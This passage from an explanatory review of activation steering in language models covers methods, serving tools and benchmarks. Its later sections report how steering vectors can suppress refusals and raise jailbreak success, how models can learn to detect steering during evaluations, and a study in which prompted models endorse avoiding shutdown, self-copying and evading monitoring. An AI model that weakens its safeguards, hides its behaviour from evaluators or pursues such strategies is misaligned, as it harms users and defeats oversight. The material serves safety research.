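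*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a different condition on real models. To switch a model from French to Japanese, for example, the method adds the steering vector only at tokens where an SAE's two strongest French features are active. Without this condition, the vector also affects text in other languages and makes the model worse at predicting that text.

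A threshold is also rather crude, since a token just above it gets the full correction. *GAPS* (2026) lists several methods that use a trained probe to scale the strength instead, and its own method selects which individual numbers in the activation to change. An activation can also point strongly in the unwanted direction even when the prompt is unlike any of the examples used to make the vector, such as a page of computer code when the examples were news articles. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prompt with the original examples. The method weakens the steering as the prompt becomes less familiar and switches it off when the prompt is less familiar than every example.

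### Rotation, transport and feedback

Conditional steering changes when the model gets a correction. Three other families of methods change the correction itself, and each addresses a different weakness of adding a constant vector.

| Method | What it does to the activation | Weakness of plain addition that it addresses | What the developer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns it within a fixed plane and keeps its length | The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on how long the activation is | The plane and the angle |
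| Transport | Rescales and shifts each number separately | A constant shift ignores how widely activations vary and can overshoot | How far to go, from 0 to 1 |
| Feedback control | Moves the projection towards a target | The shift ignores the current activation and what later layers will do to it | The target, and how heavily to penalise large changes |

**Rotation.** Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If the toy activation were ten times as long, $(10, 20, 30)$, its projection would be 22, and subtracting $2d$ would reduce it by 9% instead of 91%. *CLaS-Bench* found that low strengths are enough in early layers but later layers need higher ones, as this would lead one to expect. This growth may also partly explain why Deng and colleagues had to subtract so much in the last layer.

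*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it. The method chooses a plane containing the feature direction and a second direction, then rotates the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle. In the toy example, if the second direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, rotating the activation from about 54° to about 87° away from $d$ gives $(-0.2,\ 0.4,\ 3.71)$. The projection onto $d$ is 0.2, the same as after the subtraction, but the length remains 3.74, whereas the subtraction reduced it to 3.03.

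A given angle changes the direction of a long activation as much as that of a short one, so one setting can serve many layers. Vu and Nguyen also point out that current models rescale activations before each attention and feed-forward block, which suggests that these blocks respond mainly to direction. The rotation still affects every token unless the developer adds a condition, as in the paper's adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards the feature.

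**Transport.** A constant shift assumes that wanted and unwanted activations have the same spread and differ only in their average. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) found that the spread differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B (*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*).

Suppose that one number in the activation takes the values 0, 4 and 8 on unwanted text and 1, 2 and 3 on wanted text. The averages are 4 and 2, so a mean shift subtracts 2 and produces −2, 2 and 6. Two of these lie well outside the range that the model produces on wanted text, and later layers may respond to them unpredictably. Rodríguez and colleagues sort both lists, pair them up and fit a straight line:

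$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

Here the best fit is $\omega = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, which maps 0, 4 and 8 exactly onto 1, 2 and 3. Plain addition is the special case with $\omega = 1$. Rodríguez and colleagues show that ActAdd, CAA and several other methods have this form.

The strength setting $\lambda$ then mixes the old value with the new one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T(a)$. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the transport is complete. The $\alpha$ of plain addition has no natural upper limit. The method fits one layer at a time, starting from the first, because a correction in one layer alters what the next layer receives. When removing a behaviour, the method changes only values within the range in the examples, because the line would be a guess outside it.

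The method's main simplification is to treat each number separately, so its lines cannot capture a concept that depends on two numbers rising together. A straight line also fits poorly when the values form two clusters, although Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations form a single cluster.

**Feedback control.** A heater on a fixed setting gives out the same heat on a mild day as on a cold one, and a thermostat corrects this by measuring the temperature. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply the same idea to activations. They set a target projection $\beta^*$ and measure the gap:

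$$\text{error} = \beta^* - d \cdot h$$

Adding the error times $d$ is the smallest change that brings the projection to the target. With a target of 0.2, the first toy token has an error of −2 and the second an error of −0.4, so the second gets a fifth as much correction as the first and both finish at 0.2. But a fixed target also raises projections that start below it. A token that started at −1 would move up to 0.2, towards Chinese, whereas a cap would leave it unchanged.

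Later layers complicate this, since they may amplify the correction or cancel it. Skifstad and colleagues found that near a typical activation each layer behaves almost linearly, so that a small change $\delta$ going in comes out as roughly $A\delta$ for some matrix $A$. From these matrices, a standard technique in control engineering called the linear quadratic regulator calculates how strongly to react to an error at each layer. It balances the error that would remain against the size of the interventions. The correction at layer $k$ becomes

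$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - d_k \cdot h_k)\, K_k d_k,$$

where the matrix $K_k$ contains the calculated reaction. Skifstad and colleagues say that an earlier method in the style of industrial controllers is effectively "open-loop", because it calculates its corrections beforehand and cannot respond to the error in the current answer.

Each of these methods takes more work to set up than plain addition. Feedback control takes the most, since someone has to calculate a matrix for every layer and tune the penalties. If a fault has a clear direction and a narrow range of prompts, it seems natural to try a difference of means with a sensible threshold first.

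### Correcting the choice of tokens

A developer can also intervene when the program picks the next token, instead of changing the activations. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) adds a constant to the logits of all tokens in the wanted language, along with numbers, special characters and the token that ends the answer. Adding 2 multiplies a token's probability relative to any unboosted token by about 7.4 ($e^2$). The method requires no training and no access to activations.

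This also makes legitimate foreign words less likely. A Thai explanation of programming may need the word "Python", and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for a way to block slips without blocking legitimate foreign words.

When Qwen3 8B slipped into the wrong language, the wrong-language token was its top choice in 57% of cases, so always taking the most likely token would not solve the problem. But in 99% of cases at least one of the three most likely tokens was in the right language, so the model only needed to be kept from choosing the wrong-language ones.

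The gate is a small network that reads the model's final activation at each step. It predicts which of four families the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or all other scripts. If the model could otherwise pick a token from a forbidden family, the software removes that family from the candidates. It never blocks symbols, the "all other scripts" family, or the family of the preceding word.

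Zhang and colleagues trained the gate using the model's own most likely tokens as labels, after correcting a bias in the token scores, or logits. Each logit is the product of the activation's length, the length of the token's vector in the output layer, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Chinese and Japanese tokens in Qwen3 8B are more likely than tokens from less common scripts to have unusually long vectors, which raise their logits whatever the context. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removes this advantage. The training data contained about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

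When Qwen3 30B translated into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, the gate reduced the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.0% to 0.0%, and the share with stray Latin script from 4.4% to 0.4%. It cannot stop a slip from English into French, because both use Latin script.

For stray scripts, this is probably a better tool than steering, because it acts only where the failure occurs and doesn't change the model's computation. It works because software can identify a token's script from its characters, and so can list the tokens in an unwanted script. No such list exists for flattery or false claims, which can be expressed in ordinary words, so a developer has more reason to correct those faults by changing the activations.

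### From research scripts to serving software

Early steering experiments used scripts that attached hooks to a model in a general-purpose library. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) combines the steps in one Python toolkit, which helps users build sets of contrasting examples, computes the steering vectors, applies them and shows their effect layer by layer. It also includes tutorials. The toolkit suits people studying steering, but a company serving a model to thousands of users needs something faster.

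Many such companies use vLLM, an open-source engine that processes tokens from many requests in a single forward pass. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary vLLM gives the operator no way to read or change activations. Adding one is awkward because the requests share each pass, so the software has to track which activations belong to which request to steer one user's answer without affecting another's.

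EasySteer, from Zhejiang University, builds steering into vLLM. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) timed it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a GPU with 48 GB of memory, with interventions in all 28 layers. They used vectors of zeros so that every library ran the steering computation but produced answers of the same length. With many prompts at once and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, 22.3 times as many as the earlier library repeng, which generated 317. Another library, pyreft, generated 653. Steering reduced vLLM's normal speed by 6.5%.

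Most of this advantage comes from vLLM handling many requests together. With one prompt at a time, EasySteer generated 57 tokens per second and repeng 35, a ratio of only 1.6. The speed-up therefore matters much more for running a service or a large experiment than for chatting with a steered model at home.

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, is for researchers who want to read activations and steer very large models. Its developers timed 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU while the software recorded the activations from one layer. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool. The test measured reading, not steering, and the developers had tuned their plug-in on the same computers. They also expect a new version of a rival tool, nnsight, to be about as fast on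 a single GPU.

IBM designed vLLM Hook to let operators correct a deployed model without taking it offline for retraining. A configuration file specifies the model, the layers, the steering strength and the steering vector file, and an operator can override these settings for a single request. Version 1, from November 2026, keeps vLLM's precompiled GPU operations, so Ko and colleagues expect only a small loss of speed. They still advise operators to change as few internal states as possible.

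| Tool | Skill the user needs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Dialz | Basic Python, and the judgement to write good contrasting examples | Enough GPU memory to hold the model, about 14 GB for Llama 2 7B |
| EasySteer | Ability to install and run vLLM; a web page then handles making and applying vectors | A single 48 GB GPU was ample for the 1.5-billion-parameter test |
| vLLM-Lens | Python, a vector or probe made beforehand, and experience with GPU clusters for the largest models | Two GPUs for a 27-billion-parameter model and 16 for one with a trillion, in the developers' tests |
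| vLLM Hook | Ability to run a vLLM server and edit a configuration file, and a vector made beforehand | The GPUs that already serve the model |

These tools have removed much of the programming that steering requires. IBM's *vLLM.hook* repository installs with a few commands and includes a ready-made steering demonstration, and EasySteer comes with vectors for eight areas, including writing style, sentiment and choice of language. The user still has to decide what the examples should contrast, which layer to change and how strongly, and whether the result is better than the original. In EasySteer's own demonstration, a model steered with a happiness vector was asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, and it described the loss as "a very special and joyful occasion".

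## How reliable the corrections are and what else they change

EasySteer's happiness vector did make the model sound happier, but the reply was still a bad one. To find out whether a correction works, a developer has to answer four separate questions:

- Does the target behaviour change?
- Does the change hold on inputs that the developer didn't use to build or tune the vector?
- Does the text stay coherent and on topic?
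- Do the model's other behaviours stay as they were?

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A user who wants different behaviour can ask for it, so steering has to be compared with a good prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, and each method was given up to 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

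Wu and colleagues then used each method to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on five of the instructions and tested the best one on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, which they placed before the instruction. The score, from 0 to 2, combines a judge model's ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency. Wang and colleagues later used the same kind of score to compare SAEs.

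They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
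| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of means was among the best detectors, but its steering score was about a quarter of the prompt's. It still did better than the SAE feature in 58.7% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Linear probes detected concepts well but again steered badly.

ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples by training it for detection and steering together. In one layer of the smaller model, it scored almost as well as prompting (0.633 against 0.698). On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 in one layer and 0.401 in the other.

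*CLaS-Bench* found the opposite when it steered models towards particular languages, with difference-of-means vectors beating prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from what each benchmark steers towards. A language affects every word of an answer, so adding the same vector at every token suits it. Wu and colleagues say that the *AXBENCH* concept list leans towards particular words and misses broader ideas, and a constant push towards a narrow concept can easily crowd out the answer. *AXBENCH* also measures only whether a method can add a concept, whereas a developer correcting a fault usually wants to remove one. The low scores don't show that removal fails.

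### Which behaviours respond to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from 200 examples and applied it in one layer. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how clearly the answers showed the behaviour. For comparison, they prompted the same model to play the part.

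| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model expresses itself but cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The types also rank differently in their comparison of different vector strengths. Stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both rankings, so the order of the other types is uncertain.

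The score for misaligned behaviour suggests that a vector can capture sycophancy, which is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to reduce it. But Bas and Novak steered towards these behaviours rather than away from them, and they cite earlier work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction than the other.

### Whether the change holds on new inputs

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested steering for five behaviours in three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they built vectors from 300 multiple-choice examples. They used 50 other questions to choose the best combination of layer and strength, from 22 layers and five strengths, and tested it on another 50.

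The effect of steering varied widely. It raised the share of answers in which Gemma 2 9B chose a smaller immediate reward from 24% to 98%. It raised the share in which Llama 3.1 8B gave the sycophantic answer from 86% to at most 88%, a difference of one question.

Trying every layer and strength took 110 runs per behaviour. Hundia and colleagues shortened the search with a measure called $d'$, which shows how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering direction:

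$$d' = \frac{\text{distance between the two averages}}{\text{typical spread within each set}}$$

If the averages lie at −1 and 1 and the spread is 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Steering only in the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement. For free text, the medians were 90–100%, depending on which tokens the vector was built from.

Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two sets of examples did not predict which behaviours would respond (correlation −0.045). This is compatible with Hundia and colleagues' result, because $d'$ also accounts for the spread of the examples, and they used it to choose between layers for a single behaviour.

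Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on a particular input. This worked for some multiple-choice behaviours but was inconsistent in free text. A developer can therefore find a good layer with little compute, but cannot reliably tell in advance which answers the correction will fail to fix.

### What happens to the text

In Bas and Novak's study, steering reduced the average relevance score to 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. Coherence fell to 49.3, from about 88. These averages cover all the trials, apparently including very strong steering, so they probably exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour became clearer and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

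In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) examined this trade-off in a practical task, summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of the summaries using vectors built from 100 pairs of texts each, usually on 250 documents per setting.

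Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability. On a sentiment scale where zero is neutral, Llama 1B's news articles averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. Steering gave average scores of 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Above strength 2, the summaries deteriorated in two stages. The models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. The repetition is obvious, but a reader can easily miss an invented event in a fluent summary. Sentiment steering made the models invent facts more often than readability steering did, and larger models deteriorated less.

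Prompting hardly affected quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones, which fits the improvement with model size in *AXBENCH*. Combining prompting and steering often worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone at 1.5. Braun and colleagues also tried turning the steering vector off whenever an activation already pointed far enough towards the target. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened the correction.

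### Why one correction changes other behaviours

In the toy example from the previous section, the developer subtracted $2d$, where $d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ was the Chinese direction. Suppose that the direction $f = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ stands for a formal tone. For any steering strength $\alpha$, the projection onto $f$ becomes

$$f \cdot h' = f \cdot h + \alpha\,(d \cdot f).$$

Here $d \cdot f = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so subtracting $2d$ lowers the formal projection by 0.96. The model becomes less Chinese, but it also becomes less formal, which is unintended. The formal projection would stay the same only if the two directions were perpendicular.

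Each Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3 8B contains 65,536 features, but an activation with 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Many of the features must therefore overlap, even if only slightly.

The formula describes only the layer where the developer intervenes. Braun and colleagues found that steering Qwen3 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. Overlap alone cannot explain this difference, because $d \cdot f$ is the same in both directions. A possible reason is that toxic text is usually negative, while plenty of negative text is not toxic.

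Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this overlap into a cost. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, the collateral damage is the average squared change along the other features:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ specifies how much damage a shift does in each direction. If one direction has a weight of 9 and a perpendicular one has a weight of 1, the same shift does nine times as much damage along the first. Since nobody has a complete list of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from the model's activations on sample text. They give a high weight to directions in which those activations are usually large.

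The COAST method keeps the activation's length fixed and sets how closely it must align with the target direction. Activations of that length can be pictured as points on a globe with the target direction at the North Pole, so the required alignment is a line of latitude. Slerp, an existing rotation method, takes the shortest route to that line, which is due north. COAST searches the whole line for the point that does the least damage. If moving in any direction does equal damage, the two methods end at the same point.

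Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models by steering them towards complying with harmful requests, and measured how this affected accuracy on six general benchmarks. For the same steering effect, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. COAST made generation 0.9–4.0% slower than it was without steering.

The improvement over Slerp was much smaller. Averaged over strengths, the steering success rate rose by up to 2.1 percentage points in three models and fell by 0.7 points in the fourth, while accuracy changed by about 0.3 points or less. Most of the benefit over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp already does.

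They also report that higher collateral damage went with lower accuracy on every benchmark, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would tend to increase the damage and reduce accuracy anyway, so the correlations are weaker support than they appear. Minimising this damage is sensible, but these results don't establish that the weighting adds much in practice.

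### Ordinary vectors that change refusal

Refusal is also a trained behaviour, so a correction aimed at something else can weaken it by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made contrastive activation addition vectors for behaviours not explicitly connected with refusal, such as openness and sycophancy, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

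Some vectors raised the success rate of these attacks by up to 57 percentage points, and others cut it by up to 50. The paper writes these changes with a percent sign, but Li and colleagues calculate them by subtracting the rate without steering from the rate with it. In one of their examples, a vector for self-awareness raised the rate in Qwen 2.5 14B more than tenfold, from 4% to 42%. For harmful requests without any attack wording, the change was usually less than 15 points.

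A vector's effect on attacks is hard to predict from the name of the behaviour it targets. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more compliant model, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the steering vectors. They computed a refusal direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, then measured its cosine similarity with each steering vector. Attacks succeeded more often when the steering vector pointed away from refusal and less often when it pointed towards it. With the attack wording that showed this most clearly, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in attack success in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

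To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed it from the steering vector before use. If $r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the adjusted vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\, r.$$

Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction reduced the average change in the attack success rate by only 11–25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the removed part. In either case, a vector at right angles to one refusal direction can still weaken a model's safeguards.

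Steering that reduces successful attacks can also make a model less useful. A vector pointing towards refusal made the Qwen models reject many more harmless requests. Subtracting a sycophancy vector pushes a model in roughly the same direction, so developers who do this should check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

### When a model detects the steering

Researchers also use steering to test models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models recognise that they are being tested. It reports that four models mentioned this recognition more often when steered along a direction associated with it. The effect varied between models, and strong steering damaged their general performance, which made the results harder to interpret.

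Such tests usually assume that the model cannot detect changes to its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this assumption in seven chat models. They added a vector for a concept, such as London, and asked the model whether it detected an injected concept. Without special training, the models reported the injection in at most 8.1% of cases.

After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B reported 95.5% of injections of new concepts and correctly named the concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3% of injections. None of the seven models gave false alarms. They missed nearly all vectors that pointed well away from the ones used in training, which shows that they had learned to recognise particular directions.

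Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the originals incoherent, while the fine-tuned versions stayed fluent. The training also harmed other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

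This experiment shows that models can learn to detect steering, but not that current models routinely do so. A model that doesn't report steering may still have detected it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work on open-weight models that found signs of detection inside the network, which the last layers suppressed. If a model detected steering and changed its behaviour in response, evaluators could mistake that change for the effect of the vector.

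### Checks before relying on a correction

A developer can answer the four questions reasonably well with the following tests:

1. Compare the vector with a good prompt, and with the same prompt plus weak steering. If the prompt does as well alone, there is little reason to take on the side effects of steering.
2. Choose the layer and strength on one set of inputs and measure the result on another, using the kind of text that the model will write in practice. Rare faults need large tests. At the 0.81% rate of Qwen3 1.7B's slips into Chinese, a sample of 100 answers would contain none about 44% of the time even without a correction.
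3. Rate relevance, fluency and factual accuracy separately at the chosen strength. For summaries, compare each claim with the source.
4. Count the answers that got worse as well as those that improved. An average can hide a group of inputs on which the vector has the opposite effect.
5. Run tests of abilities that the correction should not affect, such as mathematics or answers in other languages.
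6. Measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, before and after the correction. Include attempts to get around the safeguards, because Li and colleagues found much larger changes with them. Similarity to a refusal direction can give an early warning, but low similarity is not proof of safety.
7. Repeat the main tests with a random vector of the same length. If it produces a similar change, the cause is probably general disturbance and not the chosen direction.
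8. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the vector or the other controls change.

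## Why the same intervention can help or harm

Steering tools are dual use because they can serve both protective and harmful ends. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes steering as control in both directions, which may help suppress undesirable behaviour but may also strengthen harmful behaviour. For example, a developer can count refusals before and after a correction to check that the safeguard still works. Someone who wants the model to stop refusing could use the same count to find the steering vector that reduces refusals most.

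The harm can arise in three ways:

- A user strengthens a bad behaviour, for example by adding a toxicity vector. The effect can spread. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which vectors for writing insecure code also led a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- A user weakens a safeguard. The model is already able to help with a harmful request, but its training makes it refuse, and the intervention suppresses the refusal.
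- A researcher exposes a weakness that somebody else exploits. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors made for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, a sign that its safety training is shallow. Developers can use this finding to train models more thoroughly, and attackers can use it to choose a target.

People can expose a weakness without a steering tool. Once others have read the finding, a company can't withdraw it the way it can withdraw a software library.

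### The symmetry argument

The case for calling these tools dual use rests on a short argument:

1. A behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, has a direction that a user can find.
2. Adding the direction strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.
3. The arithmetic does not depend on the user's purpose.
4. So a tool that can strengthen a safeguard can also weaken it.

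Morise (2026) warns in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that a steering direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour when applied with the opposite sign.

The claim about arithmetic is the easiest to confirm. Exchanging the two sets of texts behind a difference-of-means vector turns $v$ into $-v$. More elaborate methods often have the same property. Morise builds a safety vector from a set of harmful answers $A$ and a set of harmless answers $B$ by trying to increase

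$$J = D(A, Y) - D(B, Y).$$

Here $Y$ is the steered model, and $D$ measures how much the firing frequencies of SAE features differ between the model and the set. $D$ is zero when every feature fires equally often in both. A larger $J$ means the model has moved away from the harmful answers and towards the harmless ones. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ turns $J$ into $-J$. Even a cap, which can only lower a projection, becomes a floor if the user replaces $d$ with $-d$.

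### Does a safeguard have one direction?

There is good evidence that refusal has a usable direction, though the direction may not represent a single concept. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that one direction can control refusal. Among the ten features with the most influence on the safety vector, Morise found four that fired on safety-related content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six fired on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

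A model can also stop refusing harmful requests without helping with them. Skifstad and colleagues tested their feedback controller on 104 harmful requests. Gemma 2 9B refused all of them before steering and none afterwards, but a classifier labelled only 14% of the steered answers as harmful help. In the rest, the model neither declined nor addressed the request, which Skifstad and colleagues call "benign non-refusal". They infer that the model represents compliance and the absence of refusal in related but distinct ways. This distinction offers little lasting protection, since a more invasive version of the method raised the share of harmful answers to 77%.

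### Does the direction work equally well with either sign?

In the steered layer, the two signs have exactly opposite effects on the projection, but the effect on behaviour can still be lopsided.

When a safeguard already works well, an intervention can weaken it much more than strengthen it. Suppose that a model's probability of refusing a harmful request is $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the projection onto a refusal direction and $\sigma$ is the function that linear probes use to turn a score into a probability. At $s = 4$, the model refuses 98.2% of the time. Adding 6 to $s$ raises this to almost 100%, a gain of less than two percentage points, while subtracting 6 lowers it to 11.9%, a loss of 86 points.

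Morise's results show that steering can have much less room to improve safety than to reduce it. A judge model scored answers to jailbreak prompts from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. The average score for harmlessness was 4.47 without steering and 4.86 with the most effective vector. No method could have raised the unsteered score by more than 0.53, but it could in principle have fallen by more than 4. Morise tested steering only with the sign that improves safety, so the warning about the opposite sign is a reasonable inference, not a result.

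The Qwen team's work on endless repetition is the clearest test of whether an intervention can work in both directions. The team could reduce or induce repetition with the same features. This supports the idea that an intervention can be reversed for an ordinary fault, but it doesn't establish that every safety vector is reversible.

The symmetry argument is stronger for a general tool than for any particular vector, because steering software accepts any vector of the right length. A user who gets poor results from a reversed safety vector can build a different one. In one paper, Skifstad and colleagues used the same control method for protective and harmful ends. It reduced toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama 3 8B, and with other directions and targets it suppressed refusals in five chat models.

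### Why bad behaviour can be easier to produce

The Qwen team first tried to steer a model towards better answers during reinforcement learning, so that it could learn from them. According to *Qwen-Scope*, steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that required precise reasoning over several steps. It could also make the text less fluent, which might have taught the model to write badly. The team instead used steering to produce repetition deliberately because, in their words, "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". They give no figures for the failed attempt.

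A simple calculation shows why an intervention could plausibly harm performance more easily than improve it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. It solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. If one step becomes certain, the success rate rises to 63%, but if one step drops to 50%, the rate falls to about 32%. A push in a fixed direction is much more likely to disrupt one step than to provide what all ten need.

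Loss of fluency also matters less when the aim is to produce a fault. The model was supposed to avoid the repetitive answers, so it didn't matter if they were badly written.

But the comparison is between a very simple fault and a demanding skill, and much harmful work also takes skill. A working cyberattack needs many correct steps, so by the same reasoning steering should be poor at giving a model the skill to carry one out. The asymmetry mainly helps people who want a model to produce nonsense or abuse. Those seeking competent harmful help depend on abilities the model already has, and gain more from suppressing its refusals.

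*AlphaSteer* (2025) identifies the central problem of safety steering as making a model safer while keeping it useful. A defender wants the model to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, whereas an attacker may only want it to refuse less.

Zhu and Zhu measured part of this trade-off in OLMo 3 7B. They steered the model towards refusing harmful requests and tested its general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Steering briefly at the start of the answer achieved most of the safety effect of steering throughout. Longer steering improved safety modestly and reduced general ability more. Attackers who want competent help from a steered model face a similar trade-off.

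### Steering adds no knowledge

Plain steering adds the same few thousand numbers to a model's activations whatever the question, so it can add very little new factual information. It changes which existing abilities and beliefs the model expresses, as Bas and Novak's poor results with Marie Curie suggested.

Skifstad and colleagues' experiments on truthfulness fit this explanation. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering raised this score from 55 to 85 out of 100 but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83% to 75%. The model had presumably learned both the misconceptions and the correct answers during training, and steering made it choose the correct answers more often without making it more knowledgeable in general.

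Suppressing a model's refusals does not give it harmful information it lacks. A model with no useful information about making a weapon will comply with a request for instructions, but its answer will not be useful. This limit offers less protection with more capable models, which may contain dangerous information that only their refusals keep from users.

### Authorised and unauthorised steerability

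Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, argues that whatever makes current open-weight models easy for their builders to steer also makes them easy for attackers to steer. This creates a dilemma because safety and security place different demands on a model. Safety requires high authorised steerability, meaning that builders and users can reliably get the behaviour they intend, so that an instruction to stop takes effect. Security requires low unauthorised steerability, meaning that attackers cannot easily get behaviour the builders disallow.

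The experiment used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3: a base model, a chat model (Instruct) and a model trained for longer reasoning (Thinking), each in two sizes. The models answered 76 prompts designed to elicit instrumental strategies, which would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself or evading monitoring. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with one of two short instructions. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act until it had finished the task, and the other required it to be transparent and accept human overrides. A judge model then decided whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

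| Model | With the encouraging instruction | With the restraining instruction | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
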